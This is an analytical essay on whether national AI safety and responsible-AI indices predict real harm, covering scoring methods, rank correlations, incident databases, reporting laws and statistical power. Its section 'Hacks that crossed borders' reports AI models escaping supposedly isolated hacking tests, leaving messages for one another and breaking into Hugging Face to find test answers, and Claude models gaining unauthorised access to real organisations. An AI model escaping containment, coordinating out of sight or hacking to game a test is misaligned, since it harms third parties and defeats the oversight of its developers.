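According to Zawya's *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, China scored 68.5 points in the 2024 pilot, a close second to the United States. It came first in the 2025 edition. Zeng and colleagues attribute the swap mainly to a more lenient American approach to AI legislation. They give the example of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

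The scoring rules show how much the repeal could matter. A country gets 100 on the relevant indicator for a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 for one in preparation and 0 for neither. The indicator is one of three on legislation, legislation is one of seven dimensions in its pillar, and there are four pillars. Dropping from 100 to 50 therefore costs

$$\frac{50}{3 \times 7 \times 4} \approx 0.6 \text{ points overall}$$

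A change that small can only reverse the order of two countries whose scores were almost equal. The team also added 26 countries and four indicators, and it scores many indicators relative to the average of the countries in the index, so the new countries could shift both scores. The methodology section of the pre-release report still gives the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 for its AI law, which does not fit the explanation for the swap.

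The repeal had no comparable effect on the safety index, which came out less than three weeks later, in February 2025. The index's entry for American law was the 2015 bill on hacking threats, so the United States' first-place ranking did not depend on the order.

Both indices come from the same core team, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A national science programme in China and Beijing's science and technology commission funded the work. The rankings offer little evidence that the team favours China. The safety index places China third. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes a separate Chinese ranking that also places the United States first.

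### An assessment with tiers instead of ranks

Six of the eleven people who wrote the safety index also belong to the writing group of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The report is the first in an annual series from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng led the work with colleagues from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge. The experts and contributors include staff of the safety organisation SaferAI and of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which build or sell AI systems.

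The report assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from the most capable AI systems, using 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no questions about publicly available facts. Each country gets a tier from S (the highest) to D on each indicator. The report does not combine the tiers into a total, and it warns against reading the results as a ranking.

The rules for evidence are much stricter than in the 2025 safety index. A law counts as an AI rule only if it addresses AI or explicitly mentions it, which excludes general cybersecurity laws. Adopting a rule does not count as implementing it, which requires a record of something that happened between January 2024 and August 2026, such as an enforcement decision or an emergency exercise.

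The report treats tiers S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". These are much more common for general institutions than for the work of catching and containing failures:

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
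| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

For incident reporting, for example, a country needs three things to reach tier A: an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and public records since 2024 of officials handling specific cases. A channel or a legal duty alone earns a B. About three-quarters of the countries lack at least one of the three, or the researchers could not find it.

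Requiring real cases is a clear improvement on counting documents, but it means that a country with a good reporting law and no incidents cannot reach tier A, because its officials have had nothing to handle. Similarly, tier S for laws requires a penalty or a ban against a specific AI product, which a country may never need if its companies obey the rules. Some of the best tiers therefore go only to countries where something has already gone wrong. This is likely to make good preparation look worse than it is when researchers compare the tiers with harm.

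The assessment also depends on what is published. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that handles incidents without publicly reporting them looks the same as one that ignores them.

### How closely seven indices agree

The usual measure of agreement between indices is the correlation coefficient, which runs from 1 (the scores move together perfectly) through 0 (no linear relationship) to −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down). Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one index that the other can account for.

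*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five indices of AI readiness and digital development and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.47. Two indices with that correlation share about 22% of their variance. Adding the AGILE Index and the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33. The two additions raised the number of pairs from 10 to 21, so the 11 new pairs must have an average correlation of only about 0.2.

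| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights' readiness index and the IMF's AI Preparedness Index | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and Stanford's AI vibrancy score | 0.88 |
| AGILE and the IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| The IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and the OECD's Going Digital data | 0.05 |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

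The high correlations are between indices with similar subjects. Tortoise Media and Stanford both reward countries with strong AI research and industry, while Oxford Insights and the IMF both measure readiness. The negative correlation means that countries with the most active AI sectors tended to have lower responsible-AI scores. A country's rank can differ widely between indices. Estonia is fifth in the IMF's index and 32nd in Tortoise Media's. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, compared with only four for the United States.

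Part of the disagreement comes from which countries each index covers. Oxford Insights' index covers 183 countries in this comparison and the IMF's covers 174, from the richest to the poorest. Stanford's covers 36, so any correlation with it uses at most 36 countries. Correlations tend to be weaker among similar countries. For example, two indices can agree that Germany is ahead of Chad and still disagree about whether Germany is ahead of Japan.

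Indices can also disagree because their editions date from different years. The editions compared here run from 2023 to 2025, when many governments wrote their first AI laws. A country that passed a law in 2024 could do badly in one index and well in another, even if both scores were correct when they were made.

Differences in subject, coverage and date do not seem to fully explain why the indices disagree. When Levy Yeyati compared only the innovation and research parts of six indices, which are meant to measure similar things, the average correlation was still just 0.58. He thinks politics also contributes, as governments "invest for the index".

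His figures need some caution because one chart in the paper averages Oxford Insights' scores over 58 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and 306 elsewhere. That is far more countries than exist, so its data must contain repeated rows. If the same rows went into the correlations, some countries were counted several times. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank, is also proposing a new index, which gives him a reason to stress the faults of the existing ones. Even so, readers can easily confirm from the published rankings that countries' positions vary widely from one index to another.

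### A rank correlation worked through

Levy Yeyati did not include the safety index, but its agreement with the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, by Adeleke and colleagues, can be calculated from the two published rankings. The Global Index ranks 35 of the 40 countries in the safety index, leaving out Russia, Türkiye, Sweden, Finland and Denmark.

The first step is to rank the 35 countries from 1 to 35 in each index, leaving out all the others. The second is to take the difference between each country's two ranks, called $d$, and square it. Squaring removes the minus signs and gives large disagreements more weight. These nine countries show the range:

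| Country | Safety rank | Responsible-AI rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 26 | 1 | 25 | 625 |
| Ireland | 27 | 3 | 24 | 576 |
| China | 3 | 26 | −23 | 529 |
| Belgium | 34 | 11 | 23 | 529 |
| Saudi Arabia | 11 | 33 | −22 | 484 |
| United States | 1 | 19 | −18 | 324 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| Germany | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Switzerland | 16 | 14 | 2 | 4 |

Over all 35 countries the squares add up to 7,026. Spearman's formula turns this sum into a correlation, where $n$ is the number of countries:

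$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 7026}{35 \times 1224} \approx 0.02$$

The result would be 1 if the two rankings were identical, because every $d$ would be zero, and −1 if one were the exact reverse of the other. Shuffling one of the lists at random would give a sum of 7,140 on average, barely more than the actual 7,026. A country's place in one ranking is therefore almost useless for predicting its place in the other.

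The figure is imprecise because it is based on only 35 countries. If they were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.35. Most of them are also rich or large, and a comparison that included many poor countries might well show more agreement.

Europe accounts for much of the mismatch. The ten EU members among the 35 countries have an average rank of 22 in the safety index but between 8 and 9 in the responsible-AI index. The two indices still put those ten in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.16 among the other 25 countries.

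The two indices likely disagree in part because they treat EU institutions and laws differently, since only Adeleke and colleagues credit member states with the AI Act. If the safety team had counted the AI Office as an institution, at full marks, for the nine EU members that have none of their own, each would have gained 16.7 points. The correlation between the two indices would have risen from 0.02 to 0.30 without any change in safety in countries such as Belgium or Poland.

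### Different subjects or a wrong label

The two indices measure different things, so a near-zero correlation doesn't necessarily mean that either is flawed. A country can take labour protections and access to remedies seriously while neglecting catastrophic risk, or the reverse. On this view, readers are mistaken to expect either ranking to answer every question about AI and public protection.

That defence is weaker for the titles. Someone who sees "AI safety" on a ranking will reasonably assume that the points come from work on making AI safe. But Saudi Arabia's points for laws and frameworks come from an anti-cybercrime law and a web service called SAIFCHECK, which offers "simplified security & compliance assessments for AI models", and Argentina's place rests on its police unit. The index therefore measures something other than what its name suggests. The stricter rules in the World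 Internet Conference assessment support this criticism, since several of the same writers decided that general cybersecurity laws should not count. The responsible-AI index has a milder version of the problem because it gives points for low-carbon electricity.

Both explanations are probably true in part. The two teams would rank countries differently even with perfect evidence, and some of the evidence in the safety index is unsuited to its purpose. A fairer test would compare only the parts meant to cover the same subject, such as the responsible-AI index's indicator on safety and security policy and the safety index's pillar on laws and frameworks. If those parts also disagreed, the difference in subject would not explain the disagreement well.

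### Why agreement would not prove prediction

Even a correlation of 0.9 between the two indices would not show that either predicts harm. Both use the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, so they could share an error.

Arithmetic makes the point more exactly. Let $r$ be the correlation between two indices and $a$ the correlation between the first index and low harm. The correlation between the second index and low harm must then lie within

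$$ra \pm \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(1 - a^2)}$$

The closest pair in Levy Yeyati's comparison is Oxford Insights and the IMF, with $r = 0.93$. If Oxford Insights' index had no correlation with harm ($a = 0$), the IMF's correlation with harm could be anything from −0.37 to 0.37. Two indices that agree closely will predict harm about equally well, but both may predict it poorly.

The safety index and the responsible-AI index are almost uncorrelated ($r$ = 0.02), which also limits how well both can predict the same harm. If the safety index had a correlation of 0.9 with low harm, the responsible-AI index could reach 0.45 at most, so they cannot both be excellent predictors. Both could still be fairly good, with correlations of up to 0.71 each, if they captured separate causes of the harm. Researchers need a record of the harm itself to find out whether either index comes close to that level.

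## Choosing a safety outcome and finding data on it

Researchers who want to compare index scores with harm can use several records, all imperfect, and which one they choose partly determines which countries look safe.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD also defines serious incidents and, more severe still, disasters that disrupt a whole community or society.

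### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents | Cover many countries and many kinds of harm | Depend on what the news covers |
| Confirmed injuries or losses | Hospitals, police and courts already record many of them | Someone must show that AI contributed |
| Rights violations by governments | A known government is responsible | Secretive governments can hide them |
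| Serious failures at frontier developers | Closest to the dangers that safety-preparedness indices address | Very few countries have such developers |
| Catastrophic events | Would do the most damage | None has occurred |

Recorded incidents are the easiest data to obtain, but a simple count gives them all the same weight. For example, it would count a Taiwanese syndicate that used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people the same as a Spanish online shop that advertised handbags with AI-generated videos of a young man who does not exist. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed both in September 2026.

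Counting deaths, injuries or money lost avoids that problem. Deaths are also harder to overlook than misleading adverts, though investigators still have to establish what the AI did. The monitor lists two fatal American crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was active, and federal investigators found that the company had withheld key data. In a country where nobody asked for the data, the same crashes would be recorded as ordinary road deaths.

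Rights violations by governments are the natural test for a responsible-AI index. One example is a US Border Patrol programme that, according to the monitor, uses AI to analyse Americans' financial data and has led to unwarranted police stops. To keep the test independent of the index, researchers would need cases that have not already lowered a country's score.

Catastrophic events are the outcome that matters most to many people who work on AI safety, but they cannot yet test anything. If every country has zero catastrophes, high-scoring and low-scoring countries have the same record. Nor does the zero show that the risk is low. Suppose each of 40 countries has a 2.5% chance of a catastrophe every year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in three years is

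$$(1 - 0.025)^{40 \times 3} \approx 0.05$$

Three years without a catastrophe would only just rule out an average rate of one a year across the group. Forecasters therefore have to rely on smaller failures as warning signs, which assumes that whatever prevents small failures also prevents large ones.

### How the OECD monitor counts

The OECD monitor finds its events in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

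1. A company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event.
2. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve neither harm nor the risk of it. A larger model then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models also label the individual articles. If most of an event's articles disagree with its label, the label changes.
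4. Another model reads three of the articles and fills in details such as the type of harm and the country where the event occurred.
5. The system compares the new event with existing entries and merges those that match.

This process is fast and covers many languages, but it records many events that few people would call incidents. Of 16 entries that the monitor displayed for the first half of September 2026, eight were hazards. One was a speech in Sydney in which the head of ANZ Bank warned about job losses, which the monitor recorded as an Australian hazard. Another was a forum in Beijing where experts called for talks on AI safety, which it recorded as a Chinese hazard. A study that treated every entry as harm would therefore count this forum against China.

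The merging of articles into events is also unreliable. Entries dated 10 and 11 September both describe Anthropic's discovery that hostile groups, including one in Yemen, had misused its Claude models. One entry from 4 September combines a break-in by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can count more than once.

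The monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. The OECD accepts that these are only a subset of what happens worldwide, and it does not independently verify the news reports.

### A series that rose twentyfold

The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses an older series from the same monitor to argue that the safety environment is getting worse. The series has 366 incidents in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024. The 2024 figure runs only to October, so the monthly rate rose even faster than the annual totals.

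Much of this increase may be real, since generative AI use spread quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But news coverage of AI grew at the same time, and a system that searches the news will find more incidents when journalists write more about it.

The older method was also a looser measure of harm. Before November 2024, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a trained classifier looked for sentences in English-language articles that linked two names, such as a company and a product, to an AI incident. The definition of an incident included potential harm and "deviations from expected performance". In a test on 245 real incidents and 94 similar-looking non-incidents, the classifier found 90% of the real incidents, and 89% of the sentences it flagged described real incidents, which implies that it wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 non-incidents. It identified the type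 of harm correctly only 57% of the time.

The other main source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020 in which human editors review each submission. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, puts the database's count at 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual count stayed below 100 until 2022.

| Source | Period | Count | Average per month |
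|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, old method | 2022 | 366 | 31 |
| OECD monitor, old method | January–October 2024 | 7,979 | 798 |
| OECD monitor, new method, incidents only | January 2026, the peak month | 435 | 435 |
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 | 19 |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 | 30 |

The OECD monitor has changed what it counts, so joining its two series makes AI harm appear to have roughly halved since 2024. Stanford HAI's chart, which also applies the newer counts to earlier years, rises steeply. The OECD has been relabelling its older entries with the new method, so a researcher should download the whole series on one date and keep a copy.

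In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database grew by 55%. However, among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey had no respondents in China, and managers may not know about every failure, but it does not depend on journalists reporting incidents.

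### When the safer country reports more harm

Suppose country A has 100 AI incidents in a year and detects half of them, while country B has 200 and detects a tenth.

| | True incidents | Share detected | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Country B | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Country A has half as much harm but reports two and a half times as many incidents. The ratio of reported incidents is the ratio of true incidents multiplied by the ratio of detection rates:

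$$\frac{50}{20} = \frac{100}{200} \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$$

Reported harm is an especially difficult outcome to use when testing governance indices, because several of their components, such as access to public information, also help people detect harm. An index could therefore track real safety quite well and still correlate positively with reported harm. Researchers who study human-rights abuses face the same problem.

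Stanford HAI describes the AI Incident Database as skewed towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. The database's editors try to correct for this. They say reporting in other languages matters partly because scams often imitate people and institutions that are familiar only locally.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) shows how much one editor's decision can change a country's incident count. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country.

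Kosovo has a remarkable number of incidents for its size in the three months of new entries, in large part because of Atherton's search. It also scores zero for AI policy in the Global Index on Responsible AI, so comparing the index with these entries would overstate the evidence for the index. A similar search of the Norwegian press might turn up plenty of cases there too.

One of the new entries in the same roundup is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on a face-recognition match. The case took about five years to enter the database. A study that stops counting incidents soon after the index comes out will miss cases like this, especially in places where lawsuits are slow or there are few reporters.

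Editors' and journalists' interests also affect which kinds of harm appear. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies between outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It samples only English-language articles, so it cannot show what a monitor misses in Hebrew or Hindi. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that the themes' shares of coverage change over time. A change in a country's total can therefore reflect a change in what editors find newsworthy.

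Researchers can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose one list for a country has 50 incidents, another has 40, and 20 appear on both. The first list contains half of the incidents on the second. If it contains half of all incidents, the true total is about 100. This method works only if appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The two AI databases both draw on the news, so famous incidents tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. Court records or hospital data would make a better second list.

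### Hacks that crossed borders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models found a way out, left messages for one another in a shared system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

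KQED, a California broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but the public did not know which company's AI had caused it until OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to the disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left a connection open. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In another, a model stopped after identifying its target as real.

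The earliest of these incidents dated from April. By late July, neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. If OpenAI had said nothing, or Anthropic had not looked, the three incidents might never have entered any database. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed hacks by its models during testing. Companies that disclose such incidents may look worse than competitors that have never checked their records.

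These cases are hard to assign to a country. Anthropic is American, but it did not name the victims or their countries in its account. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders, and the agents took credentials from its servers in four regions. An event can involve a developer in one country, a testing company or user in a second, a computer in a third and victims in several more.

The OECD monitor puts a single country on each entry, and its choices are inconsistent:

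| Event | Developer | Where users or victims were | Country in the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, Russian and Yemeni groups used Claude for military and espionage work | American | Several countries | United States |
| A teenager used ChatGPT to plan a school attack | American | Argentina | Argentina |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | American | Servers in four regions | United States |

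The monitor assigned misuse of Claude to the developer's country and misuse of ChatGPT to the user's. Either choice is defensible, but mixing them makes national totals hard to interpret.

Researchers should count harms by the country where the victims live and, separately, failures by the country where the developer is based. The first count is a fair test of rules that protect residents, such as limits on police use of face recognition, while the second tests how well a government oversees its AI companies. Norway could have excellent protections for its residents and still be harmed by a San Francisco developer's failure that no Norwegian regulator could have prevented.

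The second count covers very few countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American. Matching the *Global Index for AI Safety* with these disclosures would give its top-ranked country the worst record. Most of the 40 countries would have a perfect record because they have no company capable of such a failure, so the results would be a poor measure of preparedness. Comparing companies, or the same companies before and after a new law, would be more informative than comparing countries.

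### Dividing by the right number

Larger countries have more incidents for the same reason that they have more car crashes. A fair comparison has to allow for *exposure*, meaning how much opportunity there was for harm to occur. Return to countries A and B, and suppose that researchers somehow know the true number of incidents in each:

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
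| True incidents | 100 | 200 | A |
| Per million people (10 million; 40 million) | 10 | 5 | B |
| Per million AI users (8 million; 10 million) | 12.5 | 20 | A |
| Per thousand high-stakes systems (2,000; 4,000) | 50 | 50 | Neither |

These answers are all valid, but they measure different risks. Incidents per person measure the risk to an average resident, including people who never use AI but can still be turned down for a job or arrested because of it. Incidents per user come closer to measuring the risk of using AI. Incidents per system measure how often an AI system causes harm once an organization such as a hospital or police force has put it in place.

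Dividing by use can also hide the benefit of a good policy. Suppose a government bans half of its face-recognition systems and wrongful arrests fall by half. Wrongful arrests per system stay the same, so the policy appears to have done nothing, while wrongful arrests per million people show the improvement. But harm per person can also be low only because a country is too poor to buy much AI, not because it governs AI well, so a test should report both rates.

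Population figures are easy to find, but the data for most of these denominators are weak. For AI use, the World Internet Conference report draws on the EU's statistical agency, which surveys only businesses with at least ten employees and so leaves out police forces and teenagers who use chatbots. The 2025 survey also added a question category on AI-generated images, videos and audio, so part of the growth in reported AI use since 2023 may come from the change in the questionnaire. There is no comparable count of the high-stakes systems in use in each country.

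Developers could supply better figures for their own tests. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's account includes no comparable total, so we can't tell which company's tests failed more often. Even with both rates, a comparison could mislead, because a model has fewer chances to break into a system when a test gives it a harmless writing task than when a test asks it to hack.

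The OECD uses all AI news as its denominator, and notes on its monitor that incidents have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news. This share helps to check whether the rise in incidents is only a rise in coverage. But it is a poor measure of safety, because more stories about product launches and the stock market would lower it without preventing any injuries.

### What reporting laws will add

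The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts the database's early work with US aviation, where airlines must report certain incidents by law. Several governments now place similar requirements on AI companies, but the thresholds for reporting are high.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as *SB 53*, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

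- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

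A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It is debatable whether the breach fits the last category, because the agents evaded controls during a test, but the test was of hacking rather than deception.

A state official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The Institute for Law & AI finds it "far from clear" whether the incident had to be reported under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's incidents triggered California's rules. The official count could therefore omit the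 most widely discussed AI safety failures of 2026.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Public information so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Individual reports are confidential; annual summaries start in 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, in a law modelled largely on California's | 72 hours | None, as the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
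| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay for the most capable general-purpose models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems | Reports go to regulators, with no duty to publish each one |

The EU's definition is much broader because it includes rights violations and does not require dozens of victims. A wrongful refusal of benefits could count in Portugal but would fall far below the threshold in California. Comparing the two totals would make the EU look more dangerous even if its residents suffered the same harm.

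The laws also differ in how they tie incidents to places. California collects reports from developers, wherever the victims are. In the EU, companies report incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, while reports about general-purpose models go to the European Commission's AI Office. Only the reports on high-risk systems are tied to a country in a way that suits a test of how well countries protect their residents.

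Confidentiality further limits the value of the American data. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, which may encourage companies to be frank with officials. The annual summaries will combine and anonymise cases, so outside researchers may not be able to tell where the victims were or whether two reports describe the same failure.

New reporting duties will also distort comparisons over time. Suppose country B passes a reporting law that raises its detection rate from 10% to 40% and reduces true incidents from 200 to 150. Reported incidents then triple, from 20 to 60, even though true incidents have fallen by a quarter. Country B's governance score is likely to rise in the same year, because many indices give points for new AI laws, so better governance will appear to increase harm.

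A researcher can reduce this problem by following an outcome that country B already recorded well before the law, such as deaths or court findings of wrongful arrest. Cases known only through the new duty belong in a separate series that starts when the law takes effect. The researcher should still check how each country identifies deaths, because under-counted deaths distorted comparisons between countries during the COVID-19 pandemic.

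## Testing whether a score predicts the outcome

Once researchers have chosen an outcome and a record of it, they can test whether a governance score predicts it. The main danger is having the scores and the harm data in one spreadsheet and trying combinations until something matches, so the order of the steps matters. Take the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, and wrongful arrests after a face-recognition match:

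1. Write down the outcome and its dates before looking at any results. This could be arrests made in 2027 and 2028 that a court has found wrongful by the end of 2032, since such cases can take years to surface.
2. Use a score that was public before the period began. A 2029 edition would not be a forecast, because its researchers could have read about the arrests.
3. Remove any ingredient that overlaps with the outcome. The index's penalty for unacceptable government uses covers misuse in policing, so it has to go.
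4. Adjust for exposure and reporting. Police who run a million face searches a year have more chances to arrest the wrong person than police who run a thousand, and some countries discover more of their mistakes.
5. Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as national income and the number of these arrests in earlier years.
6. Test the result on countries or years that played no part in fitting the model.

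The fourth step is the hardest to do with existing data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how common the systems are and how often people report their failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Adjusting for the quality of courts or the press would also remove part of what the score measures, because the responsible-AI index gives points for the rule of law and access to information. Researchers should therefore report the result with and without this adjustment.

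The sixth step guards against fitting noise. The World Internet Conference assessment has 22 indicators for 24 countries. A regression finds the combination of indicators that best fits the outcome. With so many indicators and so few countries, it would account for 22/23 (96%) of the variation in the harm figures on average, even if those figures were random numbers. It would then be useless for predicting harm in a 25th country.

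Leaving out one whole region at a time tests a model more strictly than holding back a random set of countries, which is not always enough. EU members share up to 18 points of their responsible-AI score, so a model fitted to Spain and Italy already reflects much of Portugal's score.

### When the outcome is already in the score

As published, the *Global Index for AI Safety* fails the third step because it already includes incident counts from the OECD's monitor. Testing it against those same counts would guarantee some agreement.

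A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the six pillars count equally, that incidents make up half of the first one, and that the pillars' ingredients are unrelated to each other. Suppose also that incidents, the other half of the first pillar and each of the remaining five pillars all vary equally between countries. The correlation between the total score and a *low* incident count is then

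$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 + 5}} \approx 0.21$$

The 0.5 in the numerator is the incidents' share of their pillar. Under the square root, 0.5 is the variance of that pillar (averaging two unrelated measures halves it) and 5 is the variance of the others. The total would therefore appear to predict safety slightly even if the institutes, laws and research in the index had no connection with it.

Using incidents from later years helps less than one might expect. Countries with many recorded incidents in 2024 will probably have many in 2027, because they will still have large AI industries and many journalists covering them. Past incidents can be used for forecasting, but they belong in the baseline. Researchers can then recalculate the index without them and test whether its other components improve the forecast.

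### What income already predicts

National income is the natural baseline for the fifth step. Levy Yeyati ran regressions of seven indices on the logarithm of GDP per capita and a marker for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. With a logarithm, each doubling of income goes with the same number of extra points. Five of his results, converted to points per doubling, are:

| Index | Points per doubling of income | Latin America and Caribbean gap | Variation accounted for (R²) |
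|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 5.6 | −12.7 | 0.36 |
| Oxford Insights' readiness index | 4.9 | −9.0 | 0.39 |
| IMF's AI Preparedness Index | 4.7 | −6.4 | 0.43 |
| AGILE Index | 2.2 | −10.0 | 0.33 |
| Stanford's AI vibrancy score | 1.0 | −1.4 | 0.03 |

Income and region together account for 36% to 43% of the variation in the three indices that cover the most countries. More than half of the variation remains unexplained, so the scores are not just a proxy for income. The unexplained part might contain useful information about safety, or it might be mostly noise and differences in method.

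These figures cover the 2023 and 2024 editions of the top three indices, and they do not separate income from region. Levy Yeyati gives no sample sizes for the regressions, and if his data contain repeated rows, as one of his charts suggests, the results will look more certain than they are. He also writes that higher income is not necessarily a precondition for AI readiness, based on the indices' innovation sub-scores, whose correlations with GDP range from 0.01 to 0.70.

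A score has incremental validity only if the part of it that income does not predict helps forecast harm. Suppose a score correlates at 0.6 with income (0.6 squared is the 36% in the table) and income correlates at 0.5 with low harm. The score would then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with low harm even if it contained no other information about safety.

Now suppose researchers find a correlation of 0.45 between the score and low harm. On its own, the score accounts for 20% of the variation in harm, while income accounts for 25%. Adding the score to income improves the prediction by

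$$\frac{(0.45 - 0.6 \times 0.5)^2}{1 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.035$$

Income and the score together account for 28.5% of the variation in the outcome. That is only 3.5 percentage points more than income alone, even though the score by itself looked almost as good a predictor as income.

The same comparison applies to the World Internet Conference assessment, which found high-income countries better prepared overall. Even if the assessment did not improve a forecast based on income, it could still help a government see which institutions it lacks.

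### How much 24, 40 or 135 countries can show

Even a well-designed test can miss a real link if it has too few countries. Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, meaning that a test would detect a link of a given size four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when no link exists. For a test that looks for correlations in either direction, the smallest correlation that meets both conditions with $n$ countries is about

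$$r = \tanh\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n - 3}}\right)$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The tanh function keeps the answer below 1.

| Countries | Assessment of that size | Smallest detectable correlation | Share of variation in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | World Internet Conference | 0.55 | 30% |
| 40 | *Global Index for AI Safety* | 0.43 | 19% |
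| 135 | Global Index on Responsible AI | 0.24 | 6% |

AI harm depends on how much AI people use, what they use it for, which companies supply it and a good deal of luck, so a policy score is unlikely to account for even 19% of the variation in harm between countries, let alone 30%. A true correlation of 0.3 would be fairly strong for such a score, but a test with 40 countries would fail to detect it more than half the time.

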